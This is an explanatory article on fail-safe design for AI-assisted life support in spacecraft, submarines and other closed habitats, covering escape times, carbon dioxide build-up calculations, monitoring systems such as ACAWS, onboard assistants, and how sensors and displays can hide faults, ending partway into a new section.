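# Fail-safe design for life-critical AI in closed habitats

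## Why is a hidden fault more dangerous in a closed habitat?

A closed habitat is a sealed space whose occupants depend on machines for breathable air and cannot leave quickly. Examples include spacecraft, space stations, submarines, research submersibles and the pressurised chambers where deep-sea divers live between shifts. Life support is the equipment that keeps pressure, oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and water within survivable limits. Fail-safe design deals with what happens when that equipment breaks, or when the sensors and software that monitor it fail. Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far had little direct authority over life support, so most of the evidence comes from older automation, accidents and simulator experiments, and applying any of it to AI requires a further inference.

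In an office, a dead ventilation fan is a nuisance, because someone can open a window or walk outside. In a closed habitat the danger depends heavily on how long it takes to get out. Rough figures:

- A space station in low Earth orbit normally has docked capsules with a seat for everyone aboard. A Russian Soyuz can land about three and a half hours after it undocks. Other capsules can take a day or more, depending on when the orbit passes a suitable landing site.
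- A spacecraft farther out has no such option. The crew of Apollo 13 needed about 87 hours to get home after an oxygen tank burst on the way to the Moon in 1970. From Mars the trip takes months.
- A healthy submersible drops its ballast and surfaces from a few kilometres down in an hour or two. One stuck on the seabed has to wait for ships. In 1973 two men spent about 76 hours in the submersible Pisces III off Ireland before rescuers raised it. (A hull collapse, like that of the Titan submersible in 2023, leaves no time for rescue.)
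- Sailors can swim up from a disabled submarine in fairly shallow water, wearing escape suits. Below that they wait for a rescue vehicle, and NATO navies plan on about 72 hours to the first rescue.
- Saturation divers live for weeks at the pressure of their working depth, so their bodies hold a great deal of dissolved gas. Bringing them back to surface pressure safely takes about a day for every 30 metres of depth, plus a day. A diver living at 150 metres is six days from the open air, even with the ship's deck just outside the chamber wall.

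All these times start when somebody learns something is wrong. A hidden fault is one that no alarm or display reveals, so while it stays hidden, nobody has begun to repair anything or to leave.

### Why switching off does not work

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a state that does not harm people. Very often that state is "off". A gas boiler's valve springs shut when the flame goes out, and a train's brakes clamp on when the air line breaks. A cold house or a stopped train is inconvenient, but the people in it can wait.

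Life support has no safe resting state. If the machine that removes carbon dioxide stops, the gas builds up to harmful levels. Life support as a whole therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing its function after a failure. Individual parts can still be fail-safe. A valve to the outside should fail shut, and closing the hatch on a leaking compartment protects everyone in the rest of the habitat.

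A case from the International Space Station illustrates both ideas, though it involved conventional fault-detection software rather than AI. Wu and Vera, in *Capability Considerations for Enhancing Safety on Long Duration Crewed Missions*, describe how, on 11 December 2013, the software cut power to a pump because the ammonia it circulated was getting too cold. The pump served one of the station's two external cooling loops, so the station lost half its external cooling. Flight controllers in Houston traced the trouble to a valve, moved heat loads to the second loop and powered down equipment. Recovery took 14 days of round-the-clock work on the ground and two spacewalks, totalling more than 12 hours, to replace the pump module.

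Shutting off the pump was a reasonable design choice. Ammonia that is too cold can freeze the water on the other side of a heat exchanger, and a burst exchanger could let toxic gas into the cabin. But the shutdown was tolerable only because a second loop was running and could carry the essential load. If that loop had had a hidden fault, shutting off the pump could have left the station with no external cooling. Fail-operational design depends on spares, so it also depends on knowing which spares work. A spare that broke unnoticed months ago gives no protection, and people may take risks they would refuse if they knew it was broken.

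### From physical state to action

Several steps separate a change in the air from a person doing something about it. With carbon dioxide they run as follows:

1. Physical state. The gas builds up because a removal unit has stopped absorbing it.
2. Sensor. An instrument turns the concentration at one spot in the cabin into an electrical signal.
3. Software. A program filters the signal and compares it with a fixed limit, or with the value that a model of the cabin predicts. The difference between a reading and its predicted value is the residual. If the model predicts 2.0 and the sensor reads 2.6, the residual is 0.6.
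4. Status report. The crew get a green light, a number or a written summary.
5. Person. Somebody reads the report and either accepts it or looks for other evidence.
6. Action. Somebody starts a spare unit, opens a canister of absorbent or moves to another compartment.

The monitor consists of the sensors and software that assess whether equipment or the habitat is healthy, and the status report is its output to people. A green light is direct evidence only of what the software computed. It is evidence about the air to the extent that the sensor and software are both working, and the light doesn't show whether they are.

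Zaccarine (2024), in *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations*, describes a similar process for habitats far from Earth. Her model covers data collection, transfer, processing and analysis, followed by decisions about whether anything needs correcting, whether the state is off-nominal (outside its expected range), and whether it is still acceptable. It also includes a step for updating the boundaries of the nominal state. This step is necessary because designers rarely get every limit right before launch, but it also means that a reading can be reclassified from abnormal to normal without any change in the air.

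Adding sensors and programs helps less if they share a weakness. A common-cause failure happens when one cause disables several supposedly separate parts or checks, as when two carbon dioxide sensors draw on the same power supply and it fails. Diverse redundancy is backup by parts that work on different principles, so that one cause is less likely to disable them all. For example, an infrared sensor could be paired with a glass tube of colour-changing chemical, which needs no electricity or software.

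Automation bias is relying on an automated report instead of looking for evidence oneself, so that a person misses a fault the report omits or acts on false advice. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable machine is therefore not necessarily complacent and may be using their attention sensibly. A fallback controller is a simple, well-tested controller that takes over when a more complex one cannot be trusted.

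### How long four people have

Time to effect is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. The occupants come through unharmed if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{effect}}$$

Physics and physiology determine how much time is available to detect a fault, decide what to do, and act. Training and good tools can shorten the time people need to decide and act. A hidden fault takes longer to detect, and every extra minute leaves less time for deciding and acting.

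For carbon dioxide the right-hand side is easy to work out. Take four people in a cabin with 100 cubic metres of air at 295 kelvin (22 °C). Each produces about 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide a day, a common planning figure for astronauts. Suppose that removal stops completely. Together the four add

$$\frac{4 \times 1.04\ \text{kg}}{24\ \text{h}} = 0.173\ \text{kg/h}$$

One mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams, so 173 grams is about 3.94 moles. The ideal gas law then gives the rise in partial pressure, which is the part of the total air pressure that one gas contributes:

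$$\Delta p = \frac{nRT}{V} = \frac{3.94 \times 8.314 \times 295}{100} \approx 97\ \text{pascals per hour}$$

Space medicine commonly measures pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and 1 mmHg is 133 pascals. The carbon dioxide pressure therefore rises by about 0.72 mmHg an hour. If it starts at 2 mmHg, it reaches 5 mmHg in a little over four hours (3 ÷ 0.72).

Outdoor air at sea level holds about 0.3 mmHg of carbon dioxide, and the American workplace limit for an eight-hour day, 5,000 parts per million, is equal to 3.8 mmHg. A level of 5 mmHg isn't fatal, but astronauts have reported headaches at levels in this range, and a headache makes a person worse at troubleshooting. At the same steady rate, the cabin would reach 30 mmHg, which American safety officials class as immediately dangerous to life or health, about 39 hours after the failure. A "time to effect" must therefore always specify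 the effect, because the cabin takes four hours to reach a level worth avoiding and a day and a half to reach one that could kill.

A loss of oxygen supply becomes dangerous more slowly. People consume oxygen at nearly the same molar rate as they produce carbon dioxide, so if the oxygen supply stopped too, its partial pressure would fall by only about 3 mmHg over those four hours, from a normal 160. A crew that watched only the oxygen reading would see almost no change.

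The four-hour estimate also generously assumes that the air is perfectly mixed and that no one is exercising or asleep in a corner. In weightlessness, warm breath does not rise, so if the fans stop along with the removal unit, carbon dioxide can gather around a sleeper's face while a sensor across the cabin reads low. Cabin volume matters even more. With the same four people in a submersible with 5 cubic metres of free air, carbon dioxide would build up twenty times as fast, at about 14.5 mmHg an hour, and would go from 2 to 5 mmHg in about 12 minutes.

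### What a refuge buys

When a repair may take longer than the fault takes to affect people, they need another place with breathable air. The International Space Station has one, and its crew used it on 5 June 2026.

Since 2019, air has leaked through cracks in the PrK, a small transfer tunnel on the International Space Station that joins the Russian Zvezda module to a docking port for cargo ships. In the first week of June, according to NASA, the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, noticed that the loss had risen to two pounds (0.9 kg) a day. The station holds roughly 1,000 cubic metres of air, weighing some 1,200 kg, so the leak was slow, at less than 0.1 per cent a day. *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks* (Billings, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell thought onboard supplies could easily make up the loss. He worried, however,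 that a small crack might suddenly grow. He thought this unlikely, but it could mean losing the station and the crew. The same fault could therefore take many months to have a serious effect at the measured rate, but far less time if the crack suddenly grew.

Roscosmos planned to cut away a bracket to inspect a suspected leak, which could have put the surrounding structure at greater risk. NASA therefore sent five of the seven people aboard the International Space Station into the docked SpaceX Dragon capsule as a "safe haven". It gave the order at 9:03 a.m. Eastern time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air*. Two cosmonauts stayed outside the Dragon to do the work, with their own Soyuz at the other end of the station. Roscosmos then chose to take measurements instead of cutting, and the shelter order ended at around 10:30,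 according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule as Russia addresses new space* (2026).

For that hour and a half, the five were already inside the capsule, with a second hull, a second air supply and a ride home. If they had waited for a pressure alarm, they would have used up part of the time to effect in reaching the capsule, and nobody could estimate how long that time was. NASA had applied the same thinking to hatches before June. Whenever anyone opened the tunnel, the crew shut the hatch between the Russian and American segments and stayed on their respective sides.

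Neither precaution required a correct diagnosis, which was fortunate because a report of "no leak" can be accurate on the day and still be a poor guide to the following month. In March 2026 a senior NASA official, Joel Montalbano, had told a congressional committee that there were no more leaks. A month later the chair of NASA's station advisory committee said that the American and Russian sides still disagreed about how serious the leaks were. After the June patches NASA again observed no leak (Mail.ru, *NASA сообщило об отсутствии утечек воздуха на российском сегменте МКС*). By late October Roscosmos was reportedly preparing to close the tunnel's hatch permanently (Rabie, 2026, *After Years of Air Leaks, Russia Is Reportedly Closing Off Part of*).

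The refuge itself can carry a hidden fault. Three Chinese astronauts were due to leave the Tiangong space station on 5 November 2025 in their capsule, Shenzhou-20. The day before, their commander, Chen Dong, was making final checks when he saw a triangular mark on the capsule's window, which he first mistook for a small leaf. David recounts in *'Some of the cracks had penetrated through'* that the crew photographed the mark with whatever they had, then confirmed it with a 40-times microscope normally used to inspect spacesuits. The window had cracked, probably because space debris hit it, and some of the cracks went right through.

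The flight engineer, Wang Jie, said he stayed calm because the outermost pane is a protective layer, two further panes bear the pressure, and the crew were safe as long as cabin pressure held. His reasoning was sound for people inside a docked capsule. It also implies that a pressure gauge would have shown nothing unusual while those two panes held, even though mission managers judged the capsule unfit to carry a crew through re-entry. A crew member found the fault by looking at the window. On a spacewalk in December, another astronaut, Zhang Lu, saw the damage from outside and also noticed fine cracks near the window.

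The Shenzhou-20 crew went home on 14 November in the capsule that had just brought their replacements. The three replacements, including Zhang, were left with the damaged capsule and a cargo ship. In 央视新闻's *面对面丨舷窗裂纹、极限出舱 他们直面考验书写中国航天新篇章* (2026), an interview by China's state broadcaster, Zhang recalled that they spent 11 days without a sound capsule. They ran extra drills for fire, pressure loss and medical emergencies, and planned to retreat into another module if necessary. China keeps a rocket and capsule on standby for such a case. It launched them without a crew on 25 November, just under three weeks after the discovery, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Repaired Shenzhou-20 Returns to Earth Empty*.

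A crew near Mars could still seal themselves into another module for as long as its own life support lasted. No standby rocket would reach them in three weeks, and a capsule alongside would offer shelter but no quick way home. Help by radio would also be slow, because a message takes up to 22 minutes each way when Mars is at its farthest, as Wu and Vera note. They argue that mission control matters most as a safety net in roughly the first hour after something goes wrong, but at that distance the first reply would take 44 minutes to arrive. A Mars crew of perhaps four or six would also struggle to replace the people on the ground. About 60 flight controllers and engineers support the space station on an ordinary day, and up to 150 may join the response to a serious fault.

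In that setting, the carbon dioxide failure takes about 248 minutes to raise the level from 2 to 5 mmHg. That is enough time for five exchanges with Earth if both ends reply immediately. If the display stays green for the first three and a half hours, the crew has 38 minutes left, and Earth's answer to their first question arrives after the cabin has passed 5 mmHg.

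## How much of life support does AI watch or control today?

AI controls almost no life support today. On the International Space Station, simple controllers run the individual machines, and people on the ground watch the data and work out what to do when something breaks. AI has appeared mainly in experiments, which gave it quite different jobs:

- A fixed control loop compares a reading with a target and adjusts a valve, heater or fan by a rule that engineers chose in advance.
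- Anomaly detection flags behaviour that differs from the normal pattern, usually without naming a cause.
- Diagnosis and advice means naming the part that has probably failed and suggesting a procedure. A person decides whether to follow it.
- Autonomous action means that software selects a response and carries it out without waiting for a person.

Software that follows a fixed rule can also act without human approval. In 2013, a program shut down the station's ammonia pump by applying a limit that engineers had already set. Autonomous action differs because the software has to choose among several possible responses.

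| Role | Flown | Tried on the ground | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed control loops | Standard on the space station | Chamber tests with people since 1966 | Loops for systems that recycle more of their air and water |
| Anomaly detection | Water analyser experiment | Neural network on recorded data from the Columbus module | Automated watch over Columbus at night and at weekends |
| Diagnosis and advice | Water analyser experiment; language-model assistants | Fault diagnosis for part of a mock habitat's power system | Fault-finding for deep-space life support |
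| Autonomous action | Scripts that start up an experiment rack | Water recovery for 16 months; a simulated empty habitat | Vehicle manager for the Gateway station, now on hold |

### Why the space station has no central controller

Many industrial control loops use three terms. If $e$ is the gap between the target and the reading, the correction is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\frac{de}{dt}$$

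The first term responds to the present gap, the second grows while a gap persists, and the third responds to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers set the three weights when they tune the controller. The controller doesn't check the sensor, so if a thermometer sticks at the target temperature, $e$ stays at zero and the loop does nothing.

NASA once expected AI to do much more in life support than it does today. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) reviews five decades of plans for supervisory control, in which a central computer changes the targets of the separate controllers to suit the whole system. For example, if water recovery fell behind, a supervisor could slow the oxygen generator, which uses up water. In 1986 NASA engineers built a prototype expert system, a program of hand-written rules, to manage faults in a carbon dioxide removal unit. A few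 years later, a project involving Boeing aimed to make life support eventually run itself on Space Station Freedom, the American station then being planned.

NASA scaled back Space Station Freedom in 1991, and its life-support machines went to the International Space Station. NASA gave up on supervisory control for them during design in the early 1990s, hoping to add it later, but didn't manage to. A 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too hard to implement.

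Jones gives no single reason for the original decision, but his history contains several. The machines do not depend on each other very tightly. In the 1966 chamber test, the room acted as a large buffer for oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, which reduced the need for close control. The four people in the earlier 100-cubic-metre example had about four hours before carbon dioxide rose from 2 to 5 mmHg, so rebalancing the system by computer every few seconds would have helped them little. In 2003, Jones and a colleague, Boulanger, also argued that advanced control made life support more complex without clearly making it more reliable. The station's equipment also kept breaking down in orbit, so NASA put its effort into machines that failed less often and were easier to repair. A supervisor could not have made those improvements by adjusting targets.

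The ground tests went better than this history might suggest. Layered control software developed for robots managed the transfer and storage of gases during a 90-day test with people in a closed chamber, and a related system ran water-recovery equipment around the clock for 16 months. Both systems operated real life-support hardware, but engineers could easily reach a broken pump. Results from simulation alone deserve less weight. In 2004 a program using reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, outperformed an expert's controller in a simulated habitat, partly by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation, so its advantage might not carry over to a real habitat.

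In 2019 Jones still found only conventional low-level controllers on the station's individual machines. Flight controllers do most of what a supervisor would have done, and more. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides their work into monitoring the spacecraft's state, planning what to do and when, executing the plan, and managing faults. Different people watch power, attitude and other systems, and they must reconcile their plans before anyone sends a command.

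### Watching 20,000 signals

The European laboratory module Columbus sends roughly 20,000 signals to a control centre at Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany. Technicians there analyse them by hand, and Airbus engineers help with complex failures. Finding the cause of a failure can take days, weeks or even months, according to *Automated Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis of the Environmental Control System* by Moddemann, Steude and colleagues.

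They began with the life-support subsystem, which alone produces more than a thousand signals, each sampled once a second. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. The network trained on two years of mostly normal data, so it should rebuild unfamiliar readings less accurately than normal ones. The size of the rebuilding error serves as the alarm signal, as a residual does.

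The error was noisy, so the team smoothed it with a five-minute moving average. A simple threshold on the average could have caught the longest anomaly in the stretch of data they plotted. Many very short anomalies disappeared in the smoothing, even though the unsmoothed error was high. For example, an error 20 times its normal size that lasts ten seconds raises a five-minute average by only about 63 per cent. The network was also poor at identifying which signals were abnormal, which was information the diagnosis software needed.

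That diagnosis step matters because symptoms can appear far from their cause. A ventilation fault can deprive people of oxygen and also keep smoke from reaching a detector. On one occasion, somebody switched on a spare fan by mistake, and the extra suction pulled loose parts against a protective grid, which clogged it and reduced the airflow. The team's diagnosis program uses logical rules about which components affect which others. The team tested it on one simulated ventilation fault, and it took two passes to narrow down the cause.

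These results are early, but Moddemann and colleagues hope such tools will let control centres move from staffing every hour of the week to eight hours on weekdays, with people on call, and save about 75 per cent of the cost. On that schedule, nobody would be at the console for 128 of the week's 168 hours. A missed anomaly would stay hidden until the next shift unless another alarm or the crew caught it. This use therefore demands much more of a tool than assisting technicians who are already watching.

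### NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning System

NASA designed the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS) to help astronauts and flight controllers deal with faults when radio delay slows conversation. *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis* (Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues) describes its four main parts: an anomaly detector, a diagnosis module, a module that traces the effects of a fault, and a display.

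The anomaly detector learns from records of normal operation. It groups past readings into boxes, each with one dimension per signal, and scores a new set of readings by its distance from the nearest box. Suppose a fan has two normal settings, with speed and airflow each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At the slow setting both lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and at the fast setting both lie between 0.7 and 0.8. A blocked filter might produce a speed of 0.75 and an airflow of 0.25. Each value would pass a separate check, but the combination lies 0.45 from either box. The method needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage when failures are rare, but it can't distinguish a dangerous new pattern from a harmless one.

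Diagnosis starts from a table of faults and tests. In this simplified example, a 1 means that the fault would make the test fail:

| Possible fault | Supply voltage | Converter voltage | Sensor data arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply dead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Converter dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide sensor dead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If only the third test fails, the two passes rule out the supply and the converter, leaving the sensor as the suspect. Without a test of converter voltage, the converter and the sensor would both remain suspects. Engineers call such a set of suspects an ambiguity group, and ACAWS prompts the operator for a manual check that would tell them apart. This reasoning works only if passed tests can be trusted. If a voltmeter sticks at a healthy value, its test passes even when the part it checks has failed, and that part is wrongly ruled out.

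The effects module then distinguishes broken parts from those that have only lost power. Later versions also list lost redundancy, including any function that one more failure would disable. A crew needs that information before relying on a spare.

NASA tested ACAWS three times with the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up on Earth. In September 2011, flight controllers in Houston worked with the habitat in the Arizona desert over a simulated communication delay. The second test was in June 2012. In the third, in September 2012, four people, including a serving astronaut, lived in the habitat for ten days. ACAWS diagnosed a fault that testers had introduced into the power supply, and a separate program guided the recovery. In manual mode, the crew carried out every step. In semi-automated mode, they confirmed the plan before the software carried it out, and in automated mode, the software notified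 them afterwards.

ACAWS was not in charge of life support in any of these tests. The team had modelled part of the power system and chosen faults that the available sensors could identify with some help from the crew. The tests involved life support indirectly, because some faults cut power to the oxygen and carbon dioxide sensors, and the test rules required those sensors to be recovered within ten minutes.

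Users liked the system and said it reduced their workload. One flight controller reported "little need for us to do anything other than concur", which Colombano and colleagues count in its favour. That is good if the diagnosis is right, but the crew and ground controllers were following the same tool, so their agreement added little independent evidence that it was. The test results also don't include a rate of wrong diagnoses for faults missing from the system's model.

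Frank reports that a later, much larger version of ACAWS for the Orion capsule covered about 3,500 failure modes and ran on a laptop, using data from Orion's first test flight. Flight controllers judged that it would help them understand failures faster, with enough training.

### Twenty-two sessions in orbit

NASA has also tested diagnosis software on the space station. In an experiment running in September 2014, astronauts used tools that normally stay with support teams on the ground to manage some non-critical laptops and an analyser that measures organic carbon in the station's water. For the analyser alone, the software monitored 22 data items, could detect 70 faults, and planned up to six activities at a time.

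Crews used the tools 22 times during the seven-month experiment. Frank reports that the crew and software together had an 88 per cent success rate in managing the analyser. That figure doesn't show how often the software was wrong, or how often an astronaut caught its mistakes. The rate is respectable for an instrument that checks water, but it would be worrying for the machine that removes carbon dioxide.

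The crews tended to follow the software's recommendations, and Frank warns that mistakes in its knowledge "will lead the user astray". They generally disregarded the anomaly detector, the part best suited to unfamiliar faults, because its alerts did not include any action to take. NASA left the detector out of later demonstrations. Daphne, a diagnosis assistant that researchers have tried with people in simulated habitats, also has an advisory role.

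### Language models on board

Since then, assistants built on large language models, which generate text in reply to questions, have reached orbit. China's assistant, Wukong, arrived at the Tiangong station by cargo ship on 15 July 2025, according to Space Daily, and was the first large AI model to operate there. BOOM's *China Deploys AI Chatbot Wukong to Support Space Missions* describes one module on the station for immediate problems and another on the ground for deeper analysis.

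Chen Dong and Wang Jie of the Shenzhou-20 crew used Wukong before a spacewalk in August 2025. China Daily (2025) reports that they asked for the work schedule a day ahead and received relevant links and guidance. Wukong draws on a knowledge base of spaceflight standards, so in this case it served as a reference tool.

In 2025 the American companies HPE and Booz Allen put a language model, Space Llama, on the International Space Station, according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. The same year, NASA and Google announced ground tests of a medical assistant that helps a crew diagnose and treat illness without a doctor on call. The assistant deals with the crew's health, not the condition of the equipment.

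Public accounts describe these assistants answering questions but describe no authority to command equipment. A published list of permissions would be stronger evidence that they lack that authority. An assistant without it can still influence life support if someone asks whether a reading matters and acts on the reply.

Developers of uncrewed satellites are going further. A Chinese satellite launched on 24 July 2026 carries a health-monitoring module adapted from a large model called Huashan. 李 (2026), in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*, reports the developer's claims that the module can diagnose faults in real time, predict hidden ones, write standard health reports and continue training in orbit. The launch began the trial, so these claims describe goals more than results. A wrong health report could lead to the loss of the satellite, but it would not endanger a crew.

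### From advice to action

In the examples of automatic action that have flown, people set the sequence of steps in advance. NASA tested scripts on the space station that started up and shut down an experiment rack after a single command from an operator. The start-up procedure issued 59 commands, monitored 236 data items, and included steps to detect and recover from faults. Flight controllers still decided when to run it.

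A vehicle manager has more autonomy. It combines fault diagnosis with a planner that works out a new schedule and an executive that issues the commands. NASA tested one on a simulated, unoccupied habitat that included air-handling life support. It monitored 208 signals, could respond to 159 faults, and handled plans of 312 steps under rules such as a 30-minute limit on how long a system could stay off. Frank reports eight test scenarios, centred on a 55-minute period without sunlight. The test came closer to autonomous life support than the flight experiments did, but only in simulation.

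NASA wanted a vehicle manager for Gateway, a small station that would orbit the Moon. Four people would have visited for about 30 days at a time, and the station had to be able to run for up to 21 days with no crew and no contact with Earth. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (2023), Aaseng, Do and colleagues tested a prototype on an engine firing. If faults disabled the main engine, the software switched to weaker engines and rearranged the schedule around a burn lasting 60 minutes instead of four. It tried to clear temporary faults up to three times before treating them as permanent. The scenarios contained four possible faults, and the model ensured each could be identified uniquely. A leak or a partly blocked air filter would be much harder to identify.

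NASA announced on 24 March 2026 that it would pause the Gateway station indefinitely and concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). Contractors had already built much of Gateway, DW (2026) reported. Berger reports in *NASA halts Northrop Grumman's work on Lunar Gateway's HALO module* that NASA has since asked Northrop Grumman to stop work on the HALO habitation module and plans to use the power and propulsion module in a nuclear-electric propulsion demonstration. The European Space Agency was continuing with its share in June, according to Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026). 24 Канал's *Друге життя Gateway* (2026) reported that by August Northrop Grumman was adapting HALO technology for the Moon base. It is unclear what will happen to the vehicle manager.

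### How much more should software do?

The argument for more autonomy is that missions far from Earth have long radio delays and small crews. In an earlier NASA study with the mock habitat, people generally found their work more mentally demanding as the one-way delay increased from a few seconds to 300 seconds. Planning and diagnosis tools reduced the load on both the crew and the ground team.

The first argument against is that there are few failures to learn from. Jones contrasts about a billion cars on the road with a single operational life-support system of the station's kind. Moddemann and colleagues had few labelled anomalies, and the records often lacked exact start and end times. Even if a detector caught all of 20 independent faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Lowering that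 bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 faults without a miss. Simulators can supply that many faults, but only ones that somebody thought to simulate.

Verification, or showing that software meets its requirements, is even harder when the software can act. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists it among the field's open problems. A person has time to object to a mistaken diagnosis, but a mistaken command to a valve can create a new fault. Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, in *HabSim-HMS*, warn that adding automated control to a complex system raises the risk of accidents. They built a simulated lunar habitat so that researchers could study health management before hardware exists.

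The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Radio delay is a strong reason to run diagnostic software on board, where the crew can use it and check its findings against what they see. It is a weaker reason to let the same software operate the valves, since ordinary control loops already handle fast corrections and a crew may have hours to make slow ones. That reasoning fails when the habitat is empty or a fault leaves only minutes to respond. Software must run an empty station that is out of contact, and the next crew would have to rely partly on that software's records to judge whether the air was safe.

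## How can a monitoring system report that all is well when it is not?

A status report can be wrong even when nearly all the equipment behind it works. Following the signal from the air to the written page, the main ways this can happen are:

1. A sensor sticks at one value or slowly drifts.
2. A good sensor sits where the air differs from the air people breathe.
3. A display shows the command that went to the equipment, whatever the equipment then did.
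4. The alarm threshold is too high for the fault.
5. A learned model, which software builds from past data, comes to treat a slow decline as normal.
6. The model receives an input unlike its training data.
7. A written summary omits a reading or invents one.

Somebody could also falsify readings deliberately, which would mislead people in much the same way as a faulty sensor.

### Sensors that stick, drift or sit in the wrong place

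Suppose a carbon dioxide sensor's reading sticks at 2.0 mmHg and the removal unit stops soon afterwards. In the earlier four-person cabin, the true level would pass 5 mmHg in about four hours while the display still showed 2.0. Software can detect this kind of fault because a working sensor's readings vary slightly. If they normally scatter by about 0.1 mmHg but stay identical for an hour, the software can flag the sensor even though the value looks normal.

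Drift is harder to catch because the reading never jumps. If a sensor's reading slips by 0.05 mmHg a month, after a year it shows 2.0 mmHg in a cabin that is at 2.6. Technicians correct drift by exposing the sensor to gas of known composition, which works as long as the bottle is labeled correctly. Kortenkamp, Biswas and Manders write in *Issues in Integrated Health Management of Life Support Systems* that life-support sensors often produce noisy output. Air and water quality are also difficult to measure in place, so reliable figures often have to come from a laboratory.

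A faulty reading can also damage equipment if a controller uses it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026) describes a satellite whose gyroscope developed a fault on 12 July 2022. The gyroscope was part of the control loop that kept the satellite pointing the right way, so the fault spread through the loop and eventually damaged the satellite's structure.

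A sensor can also accurately measure air that doesn't represent the rest of the habitat, a problem that recalibration won't fix. One mounted just downstream of a removal unit mostly measures air that the unit has just cleaned. Dempster (2008) notes in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* that if outside air leaks into an enclosure and a gas detector sits in the plume, its readings won't represent the rest of the enclosure.

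### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of a display showing a command instead of its result occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor cooling system opened when pressure rose, as it should, but failed to close when pressure fell, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and they did not heed other indications that it was open.

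The light was added to the control room as an improvement after the valve stuck open about a year before the accident, as the President's Commission also found. A light wired to the command can reveal a controller that never sends the signal, but it still indicates that the valve has closed if the signal goes out and the valve jams. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes. A switch that the valve trips when it closes would have given better evidence, and so would a flow sensor in the pipe beyond it.

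Other evidence existed, but the control room made it hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off their scales and then provided little more information than stuck ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind.

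The operators were also watching the water level in the pressuriser, a vessel that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. They feared that the system was filling completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the stuck valve, if the operators had left the emergency water running.

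Something similar could happen in a habitat with a green "fan on" light wired to the fan's switch. If the motor seizes, the light stays green because the switch is still on. An airflow sensor would catch the failure, though it would need its own test to show that it had not stuck.

### Where the oxygen went in Biosphere 2

The operators used the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much water was in another vessel. Life support also relies on such indirect measurements, which work as long as the assumed relation between the measured quantity and the inferred one holds.

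Biosphere 2 is a glass enclosure in Arizona with a volume of about 200,000 cubic metres. Eight people lived sealed inside it from September 1991 to September 1993, among planted areas that recycled much of their air. Dempster reports that oxygen fell from 20.9 per cent of the air to about 14.4 per cent over the first 475 days.

If respiration had used up the missing oxygen, carbon dioxide should have risen by about 6 percentage points, a dangerous amount, but nothing close to that rise occurred. Sixteen months in, *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), a message from inside the enclosure, stated, "We don't know where all the oxygen has gone." The residents had been running a carbon dioxide removal system, but it accounted for only some of the loss.

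Hawkins (2023) explains that two processes in Biosphere 2 together looked like a single unknown consumer of oxygen. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen and released carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the exchange, and the exposed concrete absorbed carbon dioxide and turned it into calcium carbonate. At the high carbon dioxide concentrations inside, concrete could absorb more than ten times as much of the gas as it otherwise would, so the effect was much larger than anyone expected.

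In the four-person cabin, rising carbon dioxide gives a much earlier warning than falling oxygen. In Biosphere 2, the concrete absorbed most of the excess carbon dioxide, so anyone who judged respiration by carbon dioxide alone would have badly underestimated it. People knew oxygen was declining because they measured it directly.

They could also see it because the building was so well sealed, exchanging less than 10 per cent of its air with the outside each year. If $C$ is the oxygen concentration inside, $C_a$ the concentration outside, $r$ the fraction of the air exchanged each day and $f$ the daily loss to soil and concrete, then

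$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r(C_a - C) - f$$

and the concentration settles at $C_a - f/r$. Oxygen fell by an average of 0.014 percentage points a day. With a leak of 1 per cent a day it would have levelled off only 1.4 points below normal, at 19.5 per cent. Dempster concludes from computer simulations that a leak of that size would have hidden the decline. That is a little strong, since a good meter can register 1.4 points, but the fall would have stopped growing and the crew might have blamed the meter. Adding oxygen from a tank can mask a loss in the same way, unless somebody also tracks how much the tank has supplied.

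### A fifth of the capacity gone

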